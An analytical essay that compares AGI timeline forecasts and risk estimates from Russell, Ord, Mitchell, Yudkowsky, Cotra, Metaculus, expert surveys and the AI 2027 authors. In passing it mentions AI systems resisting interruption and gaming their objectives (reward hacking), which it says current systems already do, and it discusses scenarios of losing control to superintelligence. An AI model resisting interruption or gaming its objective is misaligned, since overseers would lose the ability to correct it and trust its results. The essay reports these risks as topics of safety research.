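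Russell was more careful in an interview for the Forum itself, which the blog post *Common sense on AI* quotes. He said that human-level or superhuman AI would come after "several intrinsically unpredictable breakthroughs", and he gave no date for them in that answer.

### Eighty years

In *Human Compatible*, Russell again called the arrival of superintelligent AI inherently unpredictable. He then gave his own timeline as "say, eighty years" and described it as "considerably more conservative than that of the typical AI researcher". Hanson quotes the passage in his 2020 blog review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. In an NZ Herald interview, Russell said he expected superintelligent machines "in my kid's lifetime", which the newspaper explained as the next 70 or 80 years, but admitted that he was probably wrong.

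Eighty years from 2019 is 2099, which is also the mean of the guesses in Ford's poll. Two of Ford's anonymous interviewees chose 2098, eighty years after he spoke to them, and Russell may have been one of the two.

It is less clear that Russell was more conservative than the typical researcher. The 2016 survey's 50% date for HLMI was 2061, but Russell did not say that eighty years was his 50% date. At Davos he had said that superintelligence would *probably* arrive in his children's lifetime, which suggests a probability above 50%. If he gave it a 70% chance by 2099, and the same chance of arriving each year if it hadn't already, his 50% date would be about 2065, almost the same as the survey's. That is much earlier than 2138, the date given by the survey respondents who were asked about occupations.

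Russell was also estimating the date of a different event. HLMI had to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In Aventine's podcast interview *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell said that a dangerous machine wouldn't need to exceed human abilities in every respect, because computers already have huge advantages in speed, data and bandwidth. He was concerned with whether human intelligence would be enough to control it.

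*Human Compatible* also contains a second, much nearer timeline. Russell thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that within the next few decades machines would do essentially all routine physical and mental labour more cheaply than people. This doesn't contradict his eighty-year estimate, because routine work leaves out most of what he thought machines couldn't yet do. But it is more relevant than the more famous estimate to the question of when AI will transform the job market. Hanson, who expected ordinary AI to take centuries, thought Russell had fallen for the hype.

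### How many breakthroughs?

Russell was "fairly confident" that people had some breathing space, because superintelligence needed several major breakthroughs. He described four in the book. Two were the gaps he had named to Ford: understanding language, together with the common sense it depends on, and planning over long periods. The others were building new concepts and theories on earlier ones, and managing one's own thinking by deciding which questions are worth the effort.

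In a February 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), he still listed long-range decisions and concepts built on other concepts as missing abilities. He told Aventine that about half a dozen breakthroughs might be missing in total, counting one or two he hadn't thought of, or maybe ten, but not a hundred or a thousand. He also guessed that the field had already made 12 to 20.

These figures imply an earlier date than his own. If researchers made 12 to 20 breakthroughs in roughly sixty years, they made one every three to five years. At that pace, six to ten more would take 18 to 50 years. For AGI to take eighty years, it would have to require another 16 to 27 breakthroughs, or progress would have to be much slower.

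Russell would probably reject this calculation, and he'd have a point, because breakthroughs don't arrive on a schedule and the remaining ones may be the hardest. But that argument allows for early dates as well as late ones. He told The Daily Telegraph's *Will AI rule the world* that at least half a dozen significant steps remained, but that success could come "overnight" and that he knew serious, prominent researchers who thought there were only five years left. The eighty years therefore seems to be a judgement he made separately from the list. Readers can't check it against what AI systems learn to do, as they can with the list.

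### Ord's one in ten

Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with ours, would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. This was the largest part of his 1 in 6 estimate for all existential risks. He defined an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which could happen even if people survived under the control of machines.

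Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, published an interview in which Ord explained where the number came from. He multiplied the chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity within the century by the chance that they would then lose control of the future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord gave three reasons for the 50%: it was the typical AI expert's view, surveys of the public gave about the same answer, and it fitted his own knowledge of AI, as he had a first degree in computer science. He thought anyone with a wildly different number had the burden of defending it. *The Precipice* also starts from expert opinion, which Ord summarizes as roughly a one in two chance that within the coming century AI will outperform humans in almost every task.

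Ord's 50% doesn't quite match what the experts said. In the 2016 survey, which he quotes in the same book, the combined forecast reached 50% by 2061, so it must have been higher by 2120, when his century ends. Among respondents who named a year for HLMI, the median 90% date was only a hundred years away. But the question about occupations gave a 50% date 122 years away, which implies slightly less than 50% by 2120. Ord's figure is therefore closer to the occupations result, which he gives only in an endnote, than to the forecast he quotes in the main text.

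Ord may have rounded down, or chosen a cautious number that few people would dispute. Either way, *The Precipice* does not assume AGI by 2061. Taken literally, a 50% chance within a hundred years puts Ord's 50% date at around 2120, two decades after the end of Russell's eighty years.

The choice has surprisingly little effect on the 1 in 10 estimate. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that there was a reasonable chance, "somewhere between 5% and 95%", that people would no longer be in charge. The table gives the total risk for different pairs of assumptions.

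| Chance of smarter-than-human AI within the century | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control | 95% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3% | 5% | 24% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 48% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 18% | 86% |

If Ord had been certain that smarter-than-human AI would arrive by 2120, his estimate of 1 in 10 would only have doubled, to 1 in 5. A different figure for the chance of losing control could change the estimate far more, and he had no survey to start from for that figure. He relied mainly on how extremely difficult researchers were finding it to align AI with human values. Someone who rejects the 1 in 10 is therefore more likely to disagree with Ord about control than about timelines.

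Ord warned in the book that this figure, like each of his other estimates, could easily be three times too high or too low. He told Wiblin and colleagues that 2% was not all that different from his own number, because a little evidence could move a person from one to the other.

### Mitchell's doubts and Etzioni's rule

Melanie Mitchell, who had given Hanson one of his 5% answers in 2012, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) after a confusing meeting at Google. In Mindscape's *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, she describes going there around 2014 with her former supervisor Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter told the engineers that AI terrified him. He feared that shallow tricks would be enough to reproduce what he most admired in people, such as Chopin's music. His fear baffled the engineers,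 who thought human-level AI was imminent or at least getting much closer. Mitchell thought this very unlikely and set out to learn how far the field had come.

She concluded that AI was "far from general intelligence", in a passage quoted in Skeptic's review. She didn't believe that superintelligence was "anywhere on the horizon", and thought that people tend to overestimate AI advances and underestimate the complexity of their own intelligence.

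Mitchell borrowed her timeline from Oren Etzioni, who had polled the AAAI fellows in 2016. He jokingly advised taking your estimate, doubling it, tripling it and quadrupling it. The 2016 survey with a 50% date of 2061 put that date 42 years after Mitchell's book came out. Applying Etzioni's three steps in sequence multiplies that wait by 24, to about a thousand years. Doubling it alone gives 2103, only four years after Russell's date, and quadrupling it alone gives 2187.

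The rule would have helped in the past. Quadrupling Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast of twenty years gives a fairly sensible 2045. But the rule has no stopping point, because each new estimate can be multiplied again. It also treats every forecaster as equally overoptimistic, so Hanson's two to four centuries would become eight to sixteen. Etzioni was less extreme when he spoke about dates more seriously. Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart* reports that he didn't expect human-level AI even in twenty years, which is compatible with every estimate by Russell and Ord.

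Mitchell also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a deep-learning researcher who by then was running AI at Tesla. He had written that AI was "really, really far away", and she agreed. But he wrote this in 2012, when deep learning was only beginning to succeed. He was discussing a photograph in which Barack Obama secretly presses his foot on a scale while a colleague weighs himself. No program of the time could have understood why this was funny, but current models can explain jokes of this kind.

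Mitchell's own most testable claim was that machines were extremely unlikely ever to match people at translation and reading comprehension by learning only from online data, "with essentially no real understanding" of the language. This now looks wrong, because models that learned mostly from online text do both very well. A defender could reply that these models must have acquired some real understanding. Her claim could then still be true, but online data would have taught machines more than she expected.

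Her more general argument was from experience. The blog post *Melanie Miller says as someone who has worked in A.I. for decades* (2018), which gets her surname wrong, takes its title from her remark that she had seen similar predictions of imminent human-level AI fail and was certain that the latest ones would too. The long record of failure is a good reason to doubt such predictions, but it can't justify certainty, because if human-level AI is possible, a later prediction could be right even though the earlier ones were wrong.

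### Marcus and Davis on 2029

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, came closer to a dated forecast in *Rebooting AI* (2019). They considered Kurzweil's bet on 2029 and a suggestion by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that people should take near-term AGI seriously as a possibility. Marcus and Davis granted that both men might be right but thought this very unlikely, because AGI would need a great deal of foundational progress of a different kind from deep learning's recent successes. In particular, they thought machines needed common sense and explicit models of how the world works.

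Ord's numbers are compatible with very long odds against AGI by 2029. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a century, and the same chance of arriving each year until it does, the chance that it arrives between 2020 and 2029 is about 7%, or roughly fourteen to one against. Marcus and Davis may have had longer odds in mind, but they and Ord could all have bet against Kurzweil.

Marcus and Davis differed from Russell mainly over method. They thought the field was taking the wrong approach, so faster progress with that approach would not bring AGI much closer. Russell listed some of the same missing abilities, but he was more willing to believe that someone might supply one of them at any time.

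### Possible Minds

Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019) contains few dates. He asked 25 contributors to respond to *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a 1950 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines and society. Like his 2015 Edge question, this did not require them to name a year. Tegmark discussed timing but gave no new estimate, relying instead on polls in which most AI researchers expected AGI within decades, much as he had in *Life 3.0*.

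Other contributors discussed how far away AGI was without giving a number of years. Gopnik again compared AI with small children, this time four-year-olds. Rodney Brooks, who had given Ford the latest date of any interviewee, wrote mainly about the harm that badly designed software was already doing. Russell also contributed an essay, but his estimate of eighty years comes from *Human Compatible*.

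### Agreement about distance

Ord noticed that the two camps were closer than they sounded. In the pages that *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reprints, he writes that people who play down the risk usually say that AGI is probably decades away and that regulating AI research immediately would be a mistake. Those who urge caution, he replies, accept both points: they agree that the time frame is "decades, not years", and they typically want research on alignment instead of regulation. What remained in dispute was whether a possible threat several decades away should concern anyone now. (Ord told Wiblin (2026) that AGI could still easily be more than a decade away.)

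This is mostly right about these books. One person could believe Russell's eighty years, Ord's even chance within a century and Etzioni's "not in twenty years" all at once. Mitchell named no year, but she could have accepted Russell's date without thinking that superintelligence was on the horizon.

But "decades" can hide real differences, since it covers both 2040 and 2099. Mitchell seems to have thought even Russell's date too optimistic. A*STAR (2022), a research agency in Singapore, published slides from a lecture in which she listed his eighty-year forecast alongside Simon's twenty-year forecast and Mark Zuckerberg's hope, in 2015, of beating human-level performance at "general cognition" within five to ten years. The comparison is harsh on Russell, because his forecast cannot be proved wrong for most of a century.

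The same list contains an exception to Ord's claim. In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. Ord names Legg among the leading researchers who had warned of existential danger, so at least one person in the cautious camp had given a date much sooner than "decades" after 2020. Russell's acquaintances who thought there were only five years left were another exception. The people with the shortest timelines were often building AI, and readers who knew the subject only from these books would rarely have come across them.

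The two camps also used the word "conservative" in opposite senses. Ord recalls that everyone at the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico agreed to make "conservative assumptions" about progress, but half meant allowing for disappointingly slow progress and half meant allowing for a dangerously early arrival of AGI. Russell used the first sense when he called his eighty-year estimate "conservative". A safety engineer would use the second and plan for a date well before 2099.

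Russell also thought the practical disagreement was small. He quoted Scott Alexander's observation that sceptics and believers were both willing to let a few bright people start on the problem but didn't want anyone to panic. Hanson accepted that Russell was allowing a lot of time, but pointed out that Russell also wanted the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, a much larger request than hiring a few bright people. Hanson thought it was too early to know what such distant systems would look like, and compared the warning to one given in 1500 about nuclear weapons.

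Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* reports Etzioni's similar view that AI had a long way to go before people should worry about handing the world over to machines. In a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*, he proposed waiting for "canaries", early achievements that would show human-level AI was getting close. One was an AI doctor that could interview patients, consult colleagues and cope with unexpected complications. According to the summary in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he expected ample time to design off switches after one of these achievements. He also seemed to accept that superintelligence would be incredibly dangerous if nobody did anything about it.

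*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the same forum as the summary, agrees that an AI doctor was far off in 2020 and that human-level AGI would not be far away once such a doctor existed. The sceptic therefore saw the doctor as a useful warning, but the reply argues that people should start preparing before that warning comes.

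## Why the authors urged action without naming a date

Etzioni wanted to see clear signs of progress before anyone prepared for human-level AI. Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell thought preparation should start at once, though none of them argued that human-level AI was close. Bostrom writes in the preface to *Superintelligence* that it is "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is near or that anyone can predict its timing precisely, a passage Dafoe and Russell quote in their reply to Etzioni. Russell writes in the preface to *Human Compatible* that nobody can predict AI's timeline exactly, but that readers must still plan for machines that make much better decisions than people do.

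In a table of myths in *Life 3.0*, Tegmark includes the idea that people who worry about superintelligence think it is only years away. According to *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a Future of Life Institute web page on the same myths, most of these people guess that it is at least decades away but think making it safe could also take decades.

Russell did offer eighty years as a rough figure, but he would presumably have given the same advice if his figure had been forty.

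### Starting before the deadline

Russell's main argument was about preparation time. His 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, adapted from the book, asks what people would do if they detected a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He answers that they would start an emergency project immediately rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could know in advance how long a solution would take.

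The latest safe starting date is the arrival date minus the preparation time. If making AGI safe takes forty years and AGI arrives in 2061, the 50% date from the 2016 survey, the work has to start by 2021. If AGI arrives in 2040, the work should have started by 2000. Nobody knows how long the work will take, and it might need only five years. Russell told readers of *Scientific American* that there were probably decades to plan, and that solving the safety problem seemed feasible but not easy. He couldn't rule out that time would run out, though he didn't claim that it would.

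In November 2013, in a talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, he had asked listeners to imagine that a superior alien civilization had sent notice that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought "pandemonium" would be too weak a word for the reaction. In a later talk he turned this into an exchange of emails, in which humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply.

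Russell's comparison with an alien arrival works well against anyone who thinks thirty years is too far off to matter. But the aliens have promised to come and said roughly when, and nobody has such a promise about AI. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of ever arriving could agree with Russell about the aliens and still do nothing about AI.

Russell and Tegmark's second argument was about probability. The Future of Life Institute compares safety research to home insurance, which people buy because the chance of a fire isn't negligible, even though they don't expect one. On this view, even a modest chance that AGI will arrive early enough to cause trouble justifies a modest research budget.

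Russell also argued that nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. He had told Ford the story of Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction to explain why he disliked forecasting. In *Human Compatible*, he uses the same story to argue that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy when our future is at stake. He compares researchers who say their field will never reach its goal to a bus driver who drives towards a cliff while assuring the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first.

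Authors also have a tactical reason to avoid dates. One who warns that AGI will arrive by 2040 will look foolish in 2041, even if it arrives in 2045, and the public already remembers Simon's and Minsky's failed forecasts. Newspapers can also report an earlier date than the author gave, as Russell discovered at Davos. But leaving out the date gives only partial protection. The journalist Kevin Roose has said that safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing new systems and the world has not ended.

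### No fire alarm

Many people hoped that signs of AGI would appear early enough for people to prepare. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes a *Wired* interview in which Barack Obama said it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that would show that general intelligence was approaching. He thought that if it was three or five decades away, our children or grandchildren would "be able to see it coming and figure it out".

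Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought that signs of approaching AGI would not lead people to agree that it was time to act. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) starts with an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while the room gradually filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three didn't react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

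Yudkowsky explains this by saying that the students worried more about looking foolish than about wasting effort. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. Grace (2021) takes him to mean that no future development will prove the danger of AGI so clearly that worrying about it becomes socially acceptable.

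He expected people to be able to explain away every sign. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. A sceptic can say after each new success that the task was easier than it had seemed.

Yudkowsky also gives examples of experts who failed to foresee their own achievements. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. When Fermi called the possibility remote, the physicist Isidor Rabi objected that 10% isn't remote if people might die of it. A reader commenting on the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, where the expected wait is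 always another twenty rolls, even just before the last one.

These examples are one-sided, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which the technology arrived early. The Future of Life Institute also mentions fusion power plants and flying cars, which people are still waiting for. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that debates about AGI are largely disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the technologies themselves. That seems right here, since someone who thinks of Szilard and someone who thinks of fusion can disagree about the urgency of AGI while agreeing about every existing AI system.

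Yudkowsky had better evidence from a conference where a panel of famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The second forecast seems to have barely held, since a model reached about 90% in 2019. Yudkowsky concluded that people who struggle to say what AI won't do in two years have no grounds for confidence about what it won't do in ten.

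He was wrong about one sign, an AI that seems smart in conversation, which he treated as practically the same thing as AGI. Chatbots have become very good at conversation, and people still disagree about how close AGI is, though that disagreement fits his broader prediction.

He also distrusted promises to start later. In MIRI's early years, he had noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He advised researchers who were putting off safety work to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could, and to publish it even if it embarrassed them.

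### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the best-known objection. In a 2015 interview quoted in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to work on it productively. He didn't mind if others tried, and Fortune (2016) reports that he had no objection to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, however, he complained that policymakers were already misallocating resources to "a phantom" when AI was more likely to put people out of work.

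Russell replied that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to send the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

This answers the joke, but not Ng's claim that early work would achieve nothing. If he was right about that, an earlier date for AGI wouldn't have helped, because there would still have been nothing useful to do. Yudkowsky told anyone who thought so to sit down for two hours and sincerely look for something. Bostrom's institute had a more concrete answer. In a submission that MIRI reprints, it told the White House in 2016 that four research topics were "shovel ready":

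- supervising a system when feedback on its behaviour is sparse
- making sure that it doesn't resist interruption
- stopping it from gaming its objective, known as reward hacking
- getting it to learn what people value.

At least one of these, reward hacking, was a good choice. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject most warnings about human extinction but count reward hacking among the most plausible future risks because existing systems already do it. They also point out that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares did not anticipate today's language models. Early researchers could therefore find useful problems but also risked preparing for the wrong kind of machine, as Hanson had warned. Ng's objection was too sweeping, but it was a good reason to prefer problems that would arise in many kinds of AI.

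Ng's position was also less settled than the joke suggests. In the answer where he complained about a phantom, he admitted that nobody could predict when the next breakthrough would come, which makes it hard to be confident about "hundreds of years".

### Which risks should come first?

Governments have to decide each year how to use limited money and attention. In 2016 a White House technology committee, in a report that MIRI quotes, wrote that concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said governments should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund some research on longer-term ones. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told the White House that officials shouldn't speak of AI in alarming terms without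 a quantifiable risk. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a similar case by ranking AI risks by evidence and tractability. It puts job losses and concentrated power first because people can observe them, and misaligned superintelligence lower because it considers that risk speculative.

Russell's asteroid example shows why nearness alone is a poor way to rank risks. But the critics are partly right, because some measures are worth their cost only if AGI comes soon. Suppose two forecasters are advising a government in 2020. The early forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2100. The late forecaster gives it a 10% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2100. They agree that an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little more than a year of world output.

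The government could spend $10 billion on safety research. The results would remain useful whenever AGI arrived before 2100, and would lower the chance of a catastrophe at that point by one percentage point. For the late forecaster, the expected benefit is:

0.5 × 0.01 × $100 trillion = $500 billion

It could also spend $1 trillion on inspecting AI companies until 2040. Inspections would lower the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points, but only if AGI arrived while they were running. For the late forecaster, the expected benefit is:

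0.1 × 0.05 × $100 trillion = $0.5 trillion

| Measure | Cost | Expected benefit, early forecaster | Expected benefit, late forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $10 billion | $900 billion | $500 billion |
| Inspections | $1 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion |

Both advisers should support the research. Even if the adviser who expects AGI later assumes the benefit comes only in 2100 and discounts it by 3% a year, it is worth about $47 billion. They should disagree about the inspections, which are worth the money only if AGI has at least a 20% chance of arriving by 2040.

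The case for the research depends most on the invented figure of one percentage point for how much it would lower the risk. The adviser who expects AGI later should still support the research if it lowers the risk by more than a fiftieth of a point, but Ng would have said that in 2020 it would not lower the risk. The two advisers' dates would not settle whether he was right.

In the books of 2014–2020, the authors mostly called for research, which they could reasonably do without naming a date. Russell also asked the field to give up fixed objectives. That demanded more of researchers, so his timeline mattered more than he acknowledged.

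### A warning that cannot fail

If someone warns that AGI might come at any time, no year without AGI can prove them wrong. Barnett and colleagues, who run a company that aims to automate work, make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that superintelligent AI would have alien motives and kill everyone. They argue that a theory that makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", and they compare it to theology.

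Adding probabilities and dates would make an undated warning only a little easier to test. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each decade, the chance of five decades passing without it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so fifty years without AGI would hardly refute her forecast. Bostrom also claimed very little when he said that nobody could predict the timing, and it would be odd to require him to name a date before saying so.

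The complaint is fairer when the claim is confident. Yudkowsky had asked the panel to name something AI wouldn't do in two years, and his critics can reasonably ask what he expects to see in that time if he is right about the danger. Russell's list of missing breakthroughs at least gives readers something to check.

### With and without dates in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares still refused to give a date in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is itself a prediction with a condition and no year. In an online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they distinguish easy calls from hard ones. When Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, they write, he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They think that dangerous AI might take another ten years or follow from a breakthrough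 tomorrow, and that people must act from uncertainty or they won't act at all. (They also say that Wilbur Wright expected powered flight to take a thousand years. In 2017 Yudkowsky had said fifty.)

They were asking for much more than Bostrom or Tegmark had: an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A halt would be very expensive, but they could argue for one without giving a date because they were almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. If a halt until 2040 lowered the chance of catastrophe by 90 percentage points instead of five, it would be worth $9 trillion even to the forecaster who expects superintelligence late. A reader who doubts that certainty, as Barnett and colleagues do, has much more reason to ask when superintelligence will arrive.

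Others who were just as worried took the opposite approach. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same year, describes the arrival of superintelligence almost month by month. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, gives probabilities over periods of years in *My AI Opinions*. He sees a 25% chance that AGI, once it existed, would take less than three years to spread through society, and a 50% chance that it would take less than ten. Readers can use such numbers to choose between a cheap measure and an expensive one, and Alexander's warning doesn't depend on a single year being right.

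## How estimates shortened from 2020 to 2026

Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3. Researchers surveyed in autumn 2019 had estimated a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2060. By late 2026 some forecasters expected AI to take over AI research within about a year, while a large panel of experts still expected AGI around mid-century.

### Cotra's compute model

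In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report that tried to derive a date for transformative AI from the cost of computing. She asked how many calculations it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for them.

She took her reference points from biology. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations per second, and a person lives through 10^9 seconds by about age 32, so learning what an adult knows takes roughly 10^24 operations. At the high end, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10^41 operations. She gave most weight to figures in between, which depended on how much data a neural network of roughly the brain's size would need. She assigned a 10% probability to all these figures being too low.

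Even with a range of 10^17, large errors in the requirement shift the date by relatively few years, because affordable computing grows so fast. Suppose, in round numbers close to Cotra's, that every two and a half years the price of computing halves, better algorithms halve the amount needed, and the biggest spender doubles its budget. The largest possible training run then becomes eight times as powerful every two and a half years, and a thousand times as powerful in a little over eight. If spending stopped growing, the same thousandfold gain would take twelve or thirteen years. Someone who thought Cotra's requirement was a thousand times too low would therefore put the date about a decade later.

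Cotra's median was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. Armstrong and Sotala had complained that people who predicted AI from faster chips seldom showed that no new insight was necessary. Cotra didn't show this either, but she stated the assumption and quantified her doubt.

In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 to 35%. Deep learning had kept improving as companies scaled it up, in some areas faster than she had expected. Part of the change came from a lower threshold, because she now had in mind systems that could automate AI research and then bring about the other capabilities.

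### Metaculus

The forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, shortened much more. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Metaculus users put AGI 50 years away in 2020 and about five years away at the low point in 2024. Many users cut their estimates as language models improved in 2022 and 2023.

The forecast then lengthened. In February 2026, users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, both two years later than in the forecast from a year before. The 50% date was therefore about seven years away, up from about six.

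These figures are based on nearly 2,000 forecasts, but people who choose to forecast AGI tend to be unusually interested in AI. The group also changed as more people joined, so some of the fall since 2020 could have come from newcomers with shorter timelines. The forecasters' definition of AGI also required skill with robots, and 80,000 Hours thinks this may have made the date later than it would be for AI that does only office work. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave estimates in the same range in 2023, with about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had been much more sceptical.

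### The surveys of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports both rounds. It gives the 2016 survey's date for the full automation of labour as 2136, two years earlier than in the original paper.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 10% date | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date |
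|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a preliminary report from AI Impacts, gave the 50% date as 2059 and described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. The expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years had passed between the two estimates, so the date itself had moved only about two years earlier.

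OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the 2023 survey the 50% date for HLMI was thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The team had also invited authors from more conferences and journals, but they gave similar answers to the rest, so their inclusion doesn't explain the drop. The form of the question doesn't explain it either. People asked for a probability within a fixed number of years usually give later dates than people asked to name a year, but in 2023 even they put the 50% date 34 years away, closer than the combined figure from 2022. Those who named a year put it 17 years away.

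The researchers had changed their minds much less about particular tasks. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, and the 50% dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. In 2019, by contrast, dates for many narrow achievements had moved earlier while the date for HLMI had not changed. Dates for tasks expected within a decade have less room to move earlier, but the thirteen-year shift for HLMI still seems large by comparison. ChatGPT may have changed researchers' general sense of how close HLMI was more than their view of what remained to be done.

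Hanson's question about past progress gave a similar result to asking directly. The median answer in 2023 implied reaching human level in 19 years, by 2042.

AI Impacts summarized its 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title also calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Estimates clearly shortened, but the researchers answered before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 led other forecasters to change theirs.

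### An expert panel in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from the industry and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI, defined roughly as commercially available AI that can outdo very good professionals at almost all non-physical work for at most five times the cost.

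Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

Because of the condition, 2050 is earlier than the unconditional estimate would be. Someone with exactly these views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 50% chance only by around 2057. The panel was also estimating when its own members would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after it was developed.

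A second LEAP figure, a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, was probably misreported. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a blog post on the panel's first results, repeats that the average expert gave this chance to a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. That is hard to reconcile with an overall chance of about 20% for AGI by 2039. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's forum announcement, explains that experts were asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for events. An expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" without giving it a 23% chance of happening.

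The panel's expectations of AI's impact had been rising slowly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. The ratings rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

### The AI 2027 authors change their minds twice

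In *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding early in 2027. Its authors found this scenario plausible, but 80,000 Hours notes that an accompanying forecast gave superhuman coders only about a 25% chance of arriving that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland of Samotsvety have since published a series of revised forecasts with their colleagues at the AI Futures Project. These estimate when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

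| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's 50% date | Lifland's 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By January, their estimates were later than when they published the scenario. Their new model included much less acceleration of AI research before AI could do all the coding.

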